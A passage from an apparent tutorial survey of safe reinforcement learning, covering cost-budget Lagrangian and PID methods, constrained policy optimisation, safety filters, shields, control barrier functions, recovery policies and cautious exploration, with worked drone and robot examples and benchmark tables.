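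Testing saved versions can also miss failures that occur between saves. If the drone's policy becomes unsafe at episode 130 and recovers by episode 180, the copies from episodes 100 and 200 may both pass every test, even though the drone crashed repeatedly in between. Saving more often shortens these gaps, but testing the saved policy alone still leaves out the learner's exploration noise. Testing with the noise on shows how risky that version's exploration is, but it doesn't replace counting violations during training.

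## Can a budget on expected cost keep a learner safe while it learns?

Testing saved copies of a policy shows when a learner is unsafe but doesn't make it safer. The most common way to build safety into the learning is to subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and let the algorithm adjust the size of the penalty during training.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

In a CMDP, the learner has to maximise its expected reward R(π) while keeping its expected cost C(π) within a budget d. The Lagrangian method replaces this with a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle:

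maximise R(π) − λ·C(π)

Here λ is the penalty weight, which is never negative. With λ = 0.75, each unsafe step cancels out 0.75 units of reward. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost and updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + K·(measured cost − d))

where K is a step size. If the measured cost is 40, the budget is 25 and K is 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. If the cost later drops to 15, the weight falls by 0.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned price of constraint violation.

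### Why the cost oscillates

The weight keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the budget, the weight is too high, so the cost drops far below the budget. The weight then falls for too long, and the cost climbs back above the budget.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that learning to earn more reward raises the cost by 10 per update and each unit of weight lowers it by 5, so a weight of 2 would hold the cost steady. The table starts from a cost of 40 and a weight of 0, with the same budget and step size as above. The last two columns add a correction explained below.

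| Update | Cost, basic method | New weight, basic method | Cost, with correction | New weight, with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.75 | 40.0 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 47.2 | 2.92 | 34.7 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 4.23 | 26.7 | 2.44 |
| 7 | 11.9 | 3.45 | 23.5 | 2.02 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1.31 | 23.8 | 1.90 |
| 11 | 14.2 | 0.00 | 24.7 | 1.94 |
| 13 | 34.2 | 0.46 | 25.1 | 1.99 |
| 15 | 45.4 | 2.32 | 25.2 | 2.01 |

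Under the basic method, the weight peaks at more than twice the value needed, and the cost is back above 45 by update 15. The learner's average cost over training might still look roughly on budget.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the basic update is what control engineers call integral control, because the weight is proportional to the sum of all past errors. They saw oscillations, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments. A larger K made the oscillations smaller and shorter, but a very large one made the weight jump between extremes, and the learner earned less reward. A very small K isn't safe either, because the learner may run many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect. Yet proofs that the method converges assume that the weight changes more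 slowly than the policy.

### Damping the weight

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller for the weight:

λ = max(0, K_P·(cost − d) + K_I·(sum of past excesses) + K_D·(rise in cost since the last update))

The integral term is the basic method, with a running sum that cannot go below zero. The proportional term responds at once to the current excess and shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. The derivative term counts only increases in cost, and it can act before the cost reaches the budget. For example, at update 12 of the basic method, the cost has jumped from 14.2 to 24.2 and the weight is still 0. A derivative term with K_D = 0.1 would add 1 to the weight at that point.

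The corrected columns in the table add only a proportional term, with K_P = 0.1, to the integral term. Stooke and colleagues measure safety during training by summing the excess over the budget across updates. Over the first 18 updates of the model, this total is 165 for the basic method and 46 with the correction. Almost all of the 46 comes from the first five updates, because the learner started over budget.

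In their Safety Gym experiments, the proportional term reduced this total in all four environments where they measured it, for every K_I below 0.1. The derivative term removed the overshoot in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons.

Later evidence is less clear. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and a basic Lagrangian method built on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. In a car navigation task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID control and 64 without it. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control adds settings to tune.

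### Limiting each change to the policy

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to predict whether a change to the policy will break the budget before making it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy by maximising its predicted reward under two limits:

- The predicted cost must be within the budget.
- The new policy's action probabilities must stay close to the old ones. The measure of closeness is the average KL divergence, which is zero for identical policies, and it may not exceed a small number δ.

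The prediction uses the cost advantage of each action, meaning how much more future cost it brings than the current policy's average action in the same state:

predicted cost = current cost + (average cost advantage of the new policy's actions) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the current discounted cost is 20, the budget is 25 and γ is 0.99. A change with an average cost advantage of 0.03 has a predicted cost of 23, which is allowed. At 0.06 the prediction is 26, so CPO has to choose a different change.

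The prediction averages over the states that the old policy visits, and this is its main weakness. If the new policy flies a drone lower and faster than before, it reaches states that are missing from the average. Keeping the change small limits the error, and Achiam and colleagues prove that:

cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows a cost of 140 above the budget, although a learner with at most one unit of cost per step can never exceed 100 in total. Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that is guaranteed to stay within the budget, provided the first policy does, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

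Two further approximations affect the prediction. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), which uses CPO to make faults easier to detect, explains that CPO treats reward and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. CPO also estimates the cost advantages from a limited batch of episodes.

### Results in Safety Gym and OmniSafe

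When Ray and colleagues compared these methods in 2019, the basic Lagrangian versions did much better on safety than CPO. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, with three seeds each and a budget of 25. Each figure is relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, so 1 means equal to PPO.

| Algorithm | Cost rate during training | Final excess over budget | Final reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
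| CPO | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.784 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0.331 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.245 | 0.026 | 0.24 |

This contradicted the 2017 results for CPO, and Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in environments harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. The Lagrangian methods gave up reward for safety. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average reward was 0.0, so it stayed within budget mostly because it had not learned the task.

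A low cost rate can also add up to many violations. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a learner that met the budget of 25 exactly throughout training would be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. Over the ten million training steps of the simpler robots, that would be 250,000 unsafe steps.

OmniSafe's later plots of cost during training show large oscillations for PPO-Lagrangian and much smaller extremes for its PID version. CPO's cost also fluctuated considerably. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives figures for the end of training, after ten million steps with a budget of 25. This table summarises the results for its eight navigation tasks.

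| Algorithm | Tasks over budget | Average cost | Average standard deviation of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 8 | 32.6 | 55.0 |
| PPO with PID weight | 6 of 8 | 30.2 | 14.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6 of 8 | 28.7 | 14.3 |
| TRPO with PID weight | 4 of 8 | 24.0 | 10.5 |
| CPO | 8 of 8 | 40.1 | 16.0 |

PID control made PPO's cost far more consistent but had much less effect on TRPO's, which may partly explain why *Saute RL* reported no clear benefit from it. CPO exceeded its budget on every navigation task but stayed within it on all six tasks where a robot only had to respect a speed limit. This supports Ray and colleagues' view that CPO's predictions fail on harder tasks.

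Researchers are still trying to reduce the oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost. It reports better results than the basic and PID methods, but only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own weight, since a single weight can't reflect that some states are more dangerous than others. According to the paper, such networks make the oscillations worse, and training them stably remains an open problem. The paper proposes a method for doing so.

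### The first violation comes before the first estimate

Better control of the weight can't prevent the first violations, because all these methods estimate cost from costs the learner has already incurred. Before the first violation, every measured cost is zero. The Lagrangian weight therefore stays at its starting value of zero, and the learner maximises reward alone. CPO predicts zero cost for every policy change and allows all of them.

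No algorithm can avoid this without extra information. Suppose two identical drones start at a height of 3 m and earn the most reward at 2 m. One must stay above 1 m and the other above 2.5 m, but the learner can find out the limit only from the cost signal. Until a drone breaks its limit, the learner receives the same data from both and, with the same random seed, sends both the same commands. If it gets the first drone to 2 m, it must therefore break the second drone's limit on the way. It can be sure of keeping both drones safe only if it never goes below 2.5 m, and then the first drone never reaches 2 m.

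Rare accidents remain a problem even after the first one. The drone policy from the first section crashes in one episode out of 50. Ray and colleagues' simpler robots learned from batches of 30 episodes, and a batch of that size would contain no crash about 55% of the time. The measured cost is then zero, so the weight falls or stays at zero. PPO and TRPO also discard old batches, so once a policy stops having accidents, the learner soon has no data about them. Ray and colleagues conclude that standard learners without a memory of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They suggest that learners could need fewer violations if they stored old experience or learned a model of the system.

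### A cautious start, earlier data or a budget of zero

Starting with a high penalty weight instead of zero helps only if the first violation comes before the weight falls to zero, because the learner will then respond to that violation more strongly. Before the first violation, the weight multiplies an estimated cost that contains no information about the limit. The weight also falls while the learner is within its budget. With a starting weight of 5, a budget of 25, K = 0.05 and no violations, it falls by 1.25 per update and reaches zero after four updates.

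Starting from a safe policy is more useful. Achiam and colleagues' theoretical guarantee needs a first policy that is within the budget, and a drone that begins by hovering at 3 m avoids the crashes that random thrust would cause. However, someone must already know that hovering at 3 m is safe. The learner still has no data about the cost of flying lower, so if the reward draws it towards the limit, it finds the limit by crossing it. The first violation may come later and be milder, since each update changes the policy only a little.

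A cost estimate trained on earlier data can prevent even the first violation on a new machine, but the violations in that data had to happen either in a simulator, where they did no damage, or on another machine. If the learner collects the data itself, its violations just happen earlier, as with the two methods in the GUARD benchmark that run unconstrained for the first third of training. The estimate also becomes less reliable the more the new system differs from the old one.

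With a budget of zero, the Lagrangian weight can never decrease, because the measured cost is never below the budget. This stops the cycle in which a decreasing weight lets the cost rise again, but the weight still doesn't increase until the first violation. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) trained two simulated walking robots with a budget of zero falls, and the robots still fell during training.

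OmniSafe also lists methods that end an episode early to limit its cost. The PPO version had an average cost of 25.00, with no variation, on five of the eight navigation tasks. Ending episodes early caps the cost of each one even for an untrained learner, but it doesn't prevent violations within the cap, and stopping a real drone in mid-air is dangerous.

### Giving rare unsafe actions more weight

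SHAPO (sharpness-aware policy optimisation) aims to get more safety out of the few violations that a learner has seen. It changes how the algorithm calculates each update:

1. Calculate the gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters would most improve reward minus penalty.
2. Move a small distance in the opposite direction, to a slightly worse policy. A limit on the KL divergence, δ_down, keeps it close to the current one.
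3. Recalculate the gradient at this worse policy.
4. Return to the original policy and update it with the new gradient.

Mani and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the policy draws its action from a bell curve and the update uses a single action. If the action turned out badly, the worse policy is one that would choose it more often. The formula they derive gives these changes in the size of the update, for δ_down = 0.005:

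| Action | Turned out badly | Turned out well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common (1 standard deviation from the mean) | 1% smaller | 1% smaller |
| Rare (3 standard deviations from the mean) | 30% larger | 24% smaller |

The learner therefore moves away from rare bad actions faster and towards rare good ones more slowly. The experiments most often used a δ_down of 0.0001, which by the same formula makes the update for the rare bad action only about 4% larger. "Badly" here refers to reward and penalty combined, so an unsafe action that earns a lot of reward counts as a good one if the penalty weight is too low.

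Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to CPO, a PID-Lagrangian method and two other algorithms, and ran each with five seeds. In two Safety Gym tasks, a simple robot had to reach goals or press buttons with a cost budget of 10. In the other two tasks, a four-legged "Ant" and a two-legged "Walker2d" had to run without falling. They measured safety by cost rate over ten million steps in the first pair and by total falls over five million steps in the second. They report that SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every comparison. It also reduced the number of very costly episodes. On Walker2d, though, the 95th percentile of falls per episode stayed close to one, which suggests that at least about one episode in 20 still ended in a fall.

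Some of the improvement could come from tuning, because the researchers searched for good values of SHAPO's two extra settings but left each original algorithm at settings that others had already optimised. With the PID-Lagrangian method, however, SHAPO gave a better trade-off between reward and cost at every starting weight tested, so the gain there doesn't depend on a lucky choice of weight.

Mani and colleagues interpret the worse policy as a pessimistic guess that allows for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. With a fixed δ_down, the guess becomes more pessimistic as data accumulates. If steps were independent samples, a δ_down of 0.0001 would correspond to the 33rd percentile of the policy's plausible performance after 1,000 steps and the 8th after 10,000. Successive steps are closely related, so the real change is slower. They defend this schedule by arguing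 that strong pessimism at the start could stop the learner from exploring, but it also makes SHAPO least cautious early on, when the learner has the least data about what is dangerous.

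## Can unsafe actions be corrected before they are carried out?

A cost budget affects a learner only after violations appear in its data. A safety filter acts earlier, between the policy's decision and the motors. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter checks whether that action is safe in the present state.
3. If it is safe, the filter passes it on. If not, the filter replaces it, usually with the nearest safe action.

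Written as an optimisation, the filter finds:

executed action = the action a that minimises |a − proposed action|², subject to a being safe

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one changes the learner's behaviour as little as possible. The designs below differ mainly in how they decide whether an action is safe.

### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for machines such as robots and data-centre cooling units. It needs a measurable quantity with a limit, such as a temperature. Write c for its present value and C for the limit. A small neural network takes the state as input and outputs g, an estimate of how much each unit of action changes c. The prediction is:

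next value ≈ c + g·a

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the nearest safe action has a simple formula:

λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / g²)

corrected action = a − λ·g

Suppose a cart is at position 0.9, the limit is 1.0, and the predicted next position is 0.9 + 0.2a, where a is the action. A proposed action of 1.0 would take the cart to 1.1, which is 0.1 past the limit. Then λ = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, and the corrected action is 1.0 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which takes the cart exactly to the limit. A proposed action of 0.3 would take it only to 0.96, so λ is zero and the action stays as it is.

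With several motors, g and a are lists of numbers, but the form of the formula is the same. It assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. This restriction hampered the layer in Glossop's tests.

Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. When they instead repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted its data more accurately but the filter worked less well, apparently because the data covered less varied behaviour.

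They tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a bounded area. After each training episode they ran an evaluation episode, and none ended in a violation on any of the ten seeds. Learners that were instead penalized near the boundary had violations in a substantial share of episodes at all six penalty widths tested. However, the evaluation results exclude the random episodes that produced the network's training data, which could also end in a violation. On a real machine, that data would have to come from existing logs or from trials in which a backup controller steps in early.

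The layer also looks only one step ahead, which is a problem for systems with inertia. The drone that only rises and sinks receives a command every 0.05 seconds. In that time, full thrust leaves it only 2.5 cm higher than zero thrust would, while a drone falling at 4.9 m/s drops about 25 cm. If the layer intervenes only when the next height would be below the 1 m limit, even full thrust can't stop a drone falling that fast from crossing it.

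Dalal and colleagues deal with this by giving the filter a stricter limit than the real one. The drone dropped from 3 m must start braking at 2 m, so the filter's limit has to be a full metre above the real one. The filter then also keeps a slowly sinking drone above 2 m, even though one sinking at 0.5 m/s could stop in just over a centimetre.

### Shields and a monitor for images

A shield is a filter that identifies irrecoverable states before learning begins. In Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the designer supplies a formal safety rule and a coarse, finite model of what the environment can do. An algorithm then treats control as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows, and the controller wins by never breaking the rule. The shield permits only actions after which the controller can still win.

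One example is a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. The game for this tank has 602 states.

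A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. If it replaces the action, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing it or giving it the reward earned by the replacement. With either choice, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on.

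*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2021) extended formal checking to learners that receive images. A separate object detector locates the robot and the hazards in each image. A monitor then checks the proposed action against those positions and, if the action is unsafe, replaces it with a random safe action rather than the nearest one.

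For a robot moving towards an obstacle, their rule is equivalent to permitting acceleration a only if:

D − ε > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

Here D is the distance to the obstacle, ε is an allowance for detection error, v is the speed, T is the time between decisions and B is the maximum braking deceleration. The right side is the distance covered before the next decision plus the distance then needed to stop. Suppose the robot moves at 10 m/s, decides every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 5 m/s², and D − ε is 10.5 m. The monitor allows full braking, which needs 10 m, but rejects holding the speed until the next decision, which needs 11 m.

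An automated theorem prover checks that a robot following the rule never hits the obstacle. The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety. The learner still receives the whole image and can use it to earn reward. Hunt and colleagues compared their method with unmodified PPO and reported medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, with monitor | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor |
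| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect some objects, avoid others | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Follow another vehicle | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up objects among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the cleaning task, the robot earns reward for collecting objects. Hitting an obstacle scatters more objects for it to collect, so unsafe behaviour can increase its reward. The monitor prevented these collisions without any change to the reward function.

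### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far the system is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter limits how fast this safety distance may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 2 per second, a robot 1 m from a wall may approach it at up to 2 m/s, but a robot 10 cm away may approach at only 0.2 m/s. The distance can then shrink towards zero but never become negative.

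Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, apply this to robots whose policy chooses a velocity v. At each step, the filter solves:

minimise |v − proposed velocity|², subject to ∇h·v ≥ −α·h

where ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest. With a single constraint, the solution is a formula much like the safety layer's, so the filter is fast enough to run in thousands of simulations at once. If the robot 10 cm from the wall proposes to move towards it at 1 m/s and along it at 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the other unchanged.

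For the drone, h can't simply be the height above the limit, because thrust changes the speed first and the height only later. A suitable choice subtracts the stopping distance:

h = z − 1 − v²/19.6

where z is the height and v is the speed at which the drone is sinking. With the same mass and motors as before, the condition becomes:

thrust ≥ 19.6 − 9.8·α·h/v

With α = 2 and a drone sinking at 1 m/s, the filter requires 1 newton of thrust at a height of 2 m and 16.7 newtons at 1.2 m. Full thrust satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative, so the filter always has a permitted action. Unlike the safety layer with its fixed extra metre, this filter allows a slow descent almost to the limit.

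The condition applies at every instant, but a digital controller acts in steps. For systems whose action sets the velocity directly, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough in typical simulations.

### Predictive filters

Finding a suitable h is hard for complicated systems. A predictive filter instead searches for an escape plan at each step. The version in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) works roughly as follows:

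1. Search for a sequence of N actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, respects every constraint, and ends in a terminal safe set.
2. If such a plan exists, execute its first action and store the rest.
3. If none exists, follow the stored plan.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) defines a terminal safe set as a subset of the permitted states within which a known controller can keep the system. For the drone, this could be all states at rest at 1 m or higher, since it can hover there. If the filter finds a plan at the start and the model is correct, the system always has a safe way to continue, because the rest of the last plan still leads to the terminal set.

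The length of the plan affects how fast the filter lets the drone fly. With N = 4 steps of 0.05 seconds, the drone has to be able to stop within 0.2 seconds, so the filter can approve only plans in which the drone starts slower than about 2 m/s, even high above the ground. A longer plan allows faster flight but takes more computation.

If the model is uncertain, the real path may drift from the plan. The filter therefore puts a widening tube around the planned path and tightens the constraints so that the whole tube is safe. The real path stays inside the tube with a stated probability.

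### Recovery policies and the bias they cause

A recovery policy takes control for several steps instead of correcting a single action. *SafeExplorer* tests this on three simulated robots: the Ant; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; and Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The designer uses the body's height and tilt to define a safe region around the normal upright posture. When the robot leaves this region, a pretrained recovery policy takes over until the robot returns or falls. The region grows during training, which lets the main policy control the robot in a wider range of postures.

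Overriding the policy's actions distorts learning. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out well, and it assumes the current policy chose them. Suppose a recovery policy commands full thrust whenever a drone drops below 1.2 m, and the flights then go well. If the learner treats those commands as the main policy's own, it makes full thrust more likely below 1.2 m, although the data contain no other command there for comparison. The update no longer points in the direction that would increase the reward.

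The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by the action's probability density under the main policy divided by its density under the recovery policy. Many recovery policies always choose the same action in a given state, so they have no density to divide by. *SafeExplorer* uses a different formula:

gradient = average of [(sum of ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over steps inside the safe region) × total reward]

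Here π is the main policy. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the main policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the physical outcomes. Its logarithm is a sum in which only the main policy's terms depend on the parameters being learned. The recovery steps therefore drop out when the sum is differentiated, but their consequences still count in the total reward.

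The corrected gradient is unbiased for the combined system's reward, but not for the reward of the main policy alone. The two rewards differ by at most 2·r·β/(1−γ)², where r is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and β is the discounted share of time that the main policy alone would spend outside the safe region. With γ = 0.99, this bound is informative only if β is below 1%.

The method also trains the main policy to imitate the actions taken in a recovery, but only if the recovery succeeds. When the physics and the recovery policy are both deterministic, the method calculates the value of a state that triggers recovery by using what actually followed instead of a learned estimate.

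The table gives the number of falls over a full training run without added noise, averaged over ten seeds. "Recovery RL" is an adapted version of an earlier method that treats recovery steps as if the main policy's proposed actions had produced them.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
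| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were about as safe as *SafeExplorer* on HalfCheetah, and CPO was also about as safe on Ant. But *SafeExplorer* earned more reward than both on all three robots. On Ant, it earned 2,698, compared with 1,153 for CPO.

The corrected gradient explains only part of this. A version with the uncorrected gradient and neither addition had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls. But correcting the gradient without the additions gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah, and on Ant, imitating successful recoveries accounted for most of the difference.

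The table also omits falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning. Counting those falls against a single training run shrinks the reduction in falls compared with PPO from a factor of 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2 on Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. Reusing the recovery policy in later runs would spread those falls over more training. On Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO had without a recovery policy.

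The researchers intend the recovery policy to remain available after training. On Go1, it still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training. With recovery switched off, the trained Ant policies were still not safe, averaging 90 falls in evaluation compared with PPO's 939.

### Training with a filter, then removing it

Yang and colleagues want the finished policy to work without its filter, partly because noisy state estimates make filters difficult to run on a real humanoid. During training, their method, CBF-RL, corrects each unsafe velocity and also subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty increases with the violation of the barrier condition and the size of the filter's correction, so the learner receives more reward when it proposes safe velocities itself.

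They tested the parts separately on a task in which a simulated agent crosses a flat area with obstacles. The table shows how often the finished policy reached its goal in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

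When the filter was removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without any barrier-based protection. Its reward had not discouraged it from proposing actions that the filter would correct. Even when training included both the filter and a reward term that discouraged such actions, turning the filter off raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%.

The penalty provided most of the finished policy's safety. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be due to chance, although it grew to about four percentage points when training included random errors in the motion. The filter was more useful during learning. Both groups that trained with it avoided violations and learned faster.

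Yang and colleagues also trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and transferred it to the real machine without further training. For obstacles, h was the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as circles. For stairs, it was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next step's vertical face. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs without seeing them, including concrete stairs outdoors. It climbed steps 30 cm high, but caught its foot on them and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms.

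These trials had no runtime filter. Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts or falls there were, so the trials show that the robot can do these things but not how often it fails. All the learning took place in simulation, so the trials also don't show whether the filter would protect a real humanoid while it learns.

### Does a filter only move the problem into the model?

Each method needs information before learning starts, and its guarantee depends on that information being correct.

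| Method | What the designer must supply | What the guarantee covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety layer | a measured quantity, its limit, and data on how actions change it | the predicted next value, not the real one |
| Shield | a safety rule and a finite model of everything the environment can do | every step, if the environment stays within the model |
| Monitor for images | equations of motion, a safe start and a bound on detection error | every step, if all of these are correct and a safe action always exists |
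| Control barrier function | h, and how actions change it | all times, if the system starts safe and the controller can always meet the condition |
| Predictive filter | a model with error bounds, a terminal safe set and a controller for it | every step, or a stated probability if the error bounds are probabilistic |
| Recovery policy | a safe region and a working recovery policy | no guarantee against falls |
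| CBF-RL after the filter is removed | h during training | no guarantee |

The objection that filters only move the safety problem into the model is therefore partly right. Suppose the drone's motors have lost 10% of their maximum thrust, but the barrier function still uses the old figure. When the drone is at 2 m and sinking at 4.43 m/s, h is zero, so the filter treats the state as just recoverable. The weakened motors need 1.25 m to stop the drone, so it sinks to 0.75 m. A wrong sensor reading can cause a similar failure, because the filter then checks the wrong state.

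Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small departures from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it permits some constraint violation. Solving this problem guides the system back to states where the ordinary filter works, but it can't undo a violation that has already happened. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that no method can verify the error bound of an object detector, and that bounded errors may not cover all the ways a detector can fail.

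Still, a filter's model can be much simpler than the full control problem. The water-tank shield needs limits on the flow but no information about the heater's energy use, which the learner is trying to reduce. Engineers can also check a filter's model before training and monitor whether the machine still matches it, which is easier than checking a neural network that changes after every batch of episodes.

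The benefit is smaller if the model comes from data. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the analysis must then treat the model's error as a bounded disturbance or a probability distribution. They also note that some models with built-in uncertainty estimates become overconfident if their basic form is wrong.

### Do filters make learners too cautious?

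A filter that forbids too much can prevent a learner from finding good behaviour. Yang and colleagues criticise permanent filters for this reason, saying that aggressive filtering may keep a complex robot from discovering new or efficient movements.

The experiments show a smaller loss of performance than this suggests. Dalal and colleagues' learners converged faster with the safety layer, and on the spaceship tasks it was the only method tested that learned successfully. Hunt and colleagues' learners earned about as much reward as PPO, or more. Some of this advantage comes from the tasks, because when a violation ends the episode, an unfiltered learner loses practice time after every mistake. A filter helps less when the best behaviour is close to the safety limit, where it intervenes most.

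Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in the filtered environment is also the best among all policies that take only actions the monitor allows. The filter can therefore exclude a better safe policy only if the monitor blocks some safe actions.

How strict a shield needs to be depends on how much its designer knows about the system. The water-tank shield must allow for an inflow of 2 litres per second and no outflow. If the real inflow were always 1 litre per second and the outflow half a litre per second, opening the valve for three seconds at 97 litres would raise the level to only 98.5 litres. The shield will still block this action until somebody measures the flows and gives it tighter bounds.

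## Can a learner explore only where it knows enough to be safe?

A learner can take its own measurements of the system if it starts from behaviour that is already safe and tries new actions only where it can predict the outcome well enough. Each result improves its predictions and lets it explore a little further.

### Small changes to a safe baseline

An early method by García and Fernández makes no predictions. It needs a baseline policy that is safe but performs poorly, and it works as follows:

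1. Run the baseline and store pairs of states and actions. A state counts as known if a stored state lies within a set distance of it, by default the average distance that the system moves in one step.
2. In a known state, take the stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
3. In an unknown state, follow the baseline until the system is back in a known state.
4. If the episode's reward is within 5% of the best so far, replace stored actions with noisy ones that turned out better than expected, and store the unknown states with the baseline's actions.

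In one test, a simulated car had to steer around an obstacle into a garage, with steering commands between −1 and 1. The baseline took the longer route. The table gives averages over ten runs of 500 attempts.

| Exploration noise σ | Collisions | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | no improvement |
| 0.0009 | 0 | slightly better |
| 0.09 | 78.8 | highest |
| 0.9 | many more | lower again |

With σ = 0.09, the car found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle, but it collided in about one attempt in six. The best amount of noise also varies between tasks, and on pole-balancing it was 0.00009. García and Fernández suggest starting with almost no noise and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great, which means the designer learns how risky a noise level is by causing failures.

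The fallback works only where the baseline is safe. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering, the car kept colliding even with σ = 0. In a helicopter task, they replaced the safe starting policy with one that crashed occasionally. The learner still became nearly optimal, but it crashed more often while learning.

The method measures only how near a state is to earlier data, so a known state can also be close to danger. At the start of the pole-balancing task, some known states were close to the failure limits. In the runs with the most productive noise level, 126 of 243 failures came in the first third of training.

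### A prediction with an error bar

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar. It assumes that similar inputs lead to similar results, so the bar is narrow near past measurements and wide far from them. The width represents epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as data arrive. A learner can then treat an outcome as safe only if the pessimistic end of the bar is safe:

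predicted height − β × uncertainty ≥ minimum height

where β is a multiplier that sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose a drone has a floor of 0.10 m, β is 2, and the model predicts that a command will take the drone to 0.25 m.

| Uncertainty | Pessimistic height | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 m | 0.25 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.15 m | yes |
| 0.10 m | 0.25 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.05 m | no |

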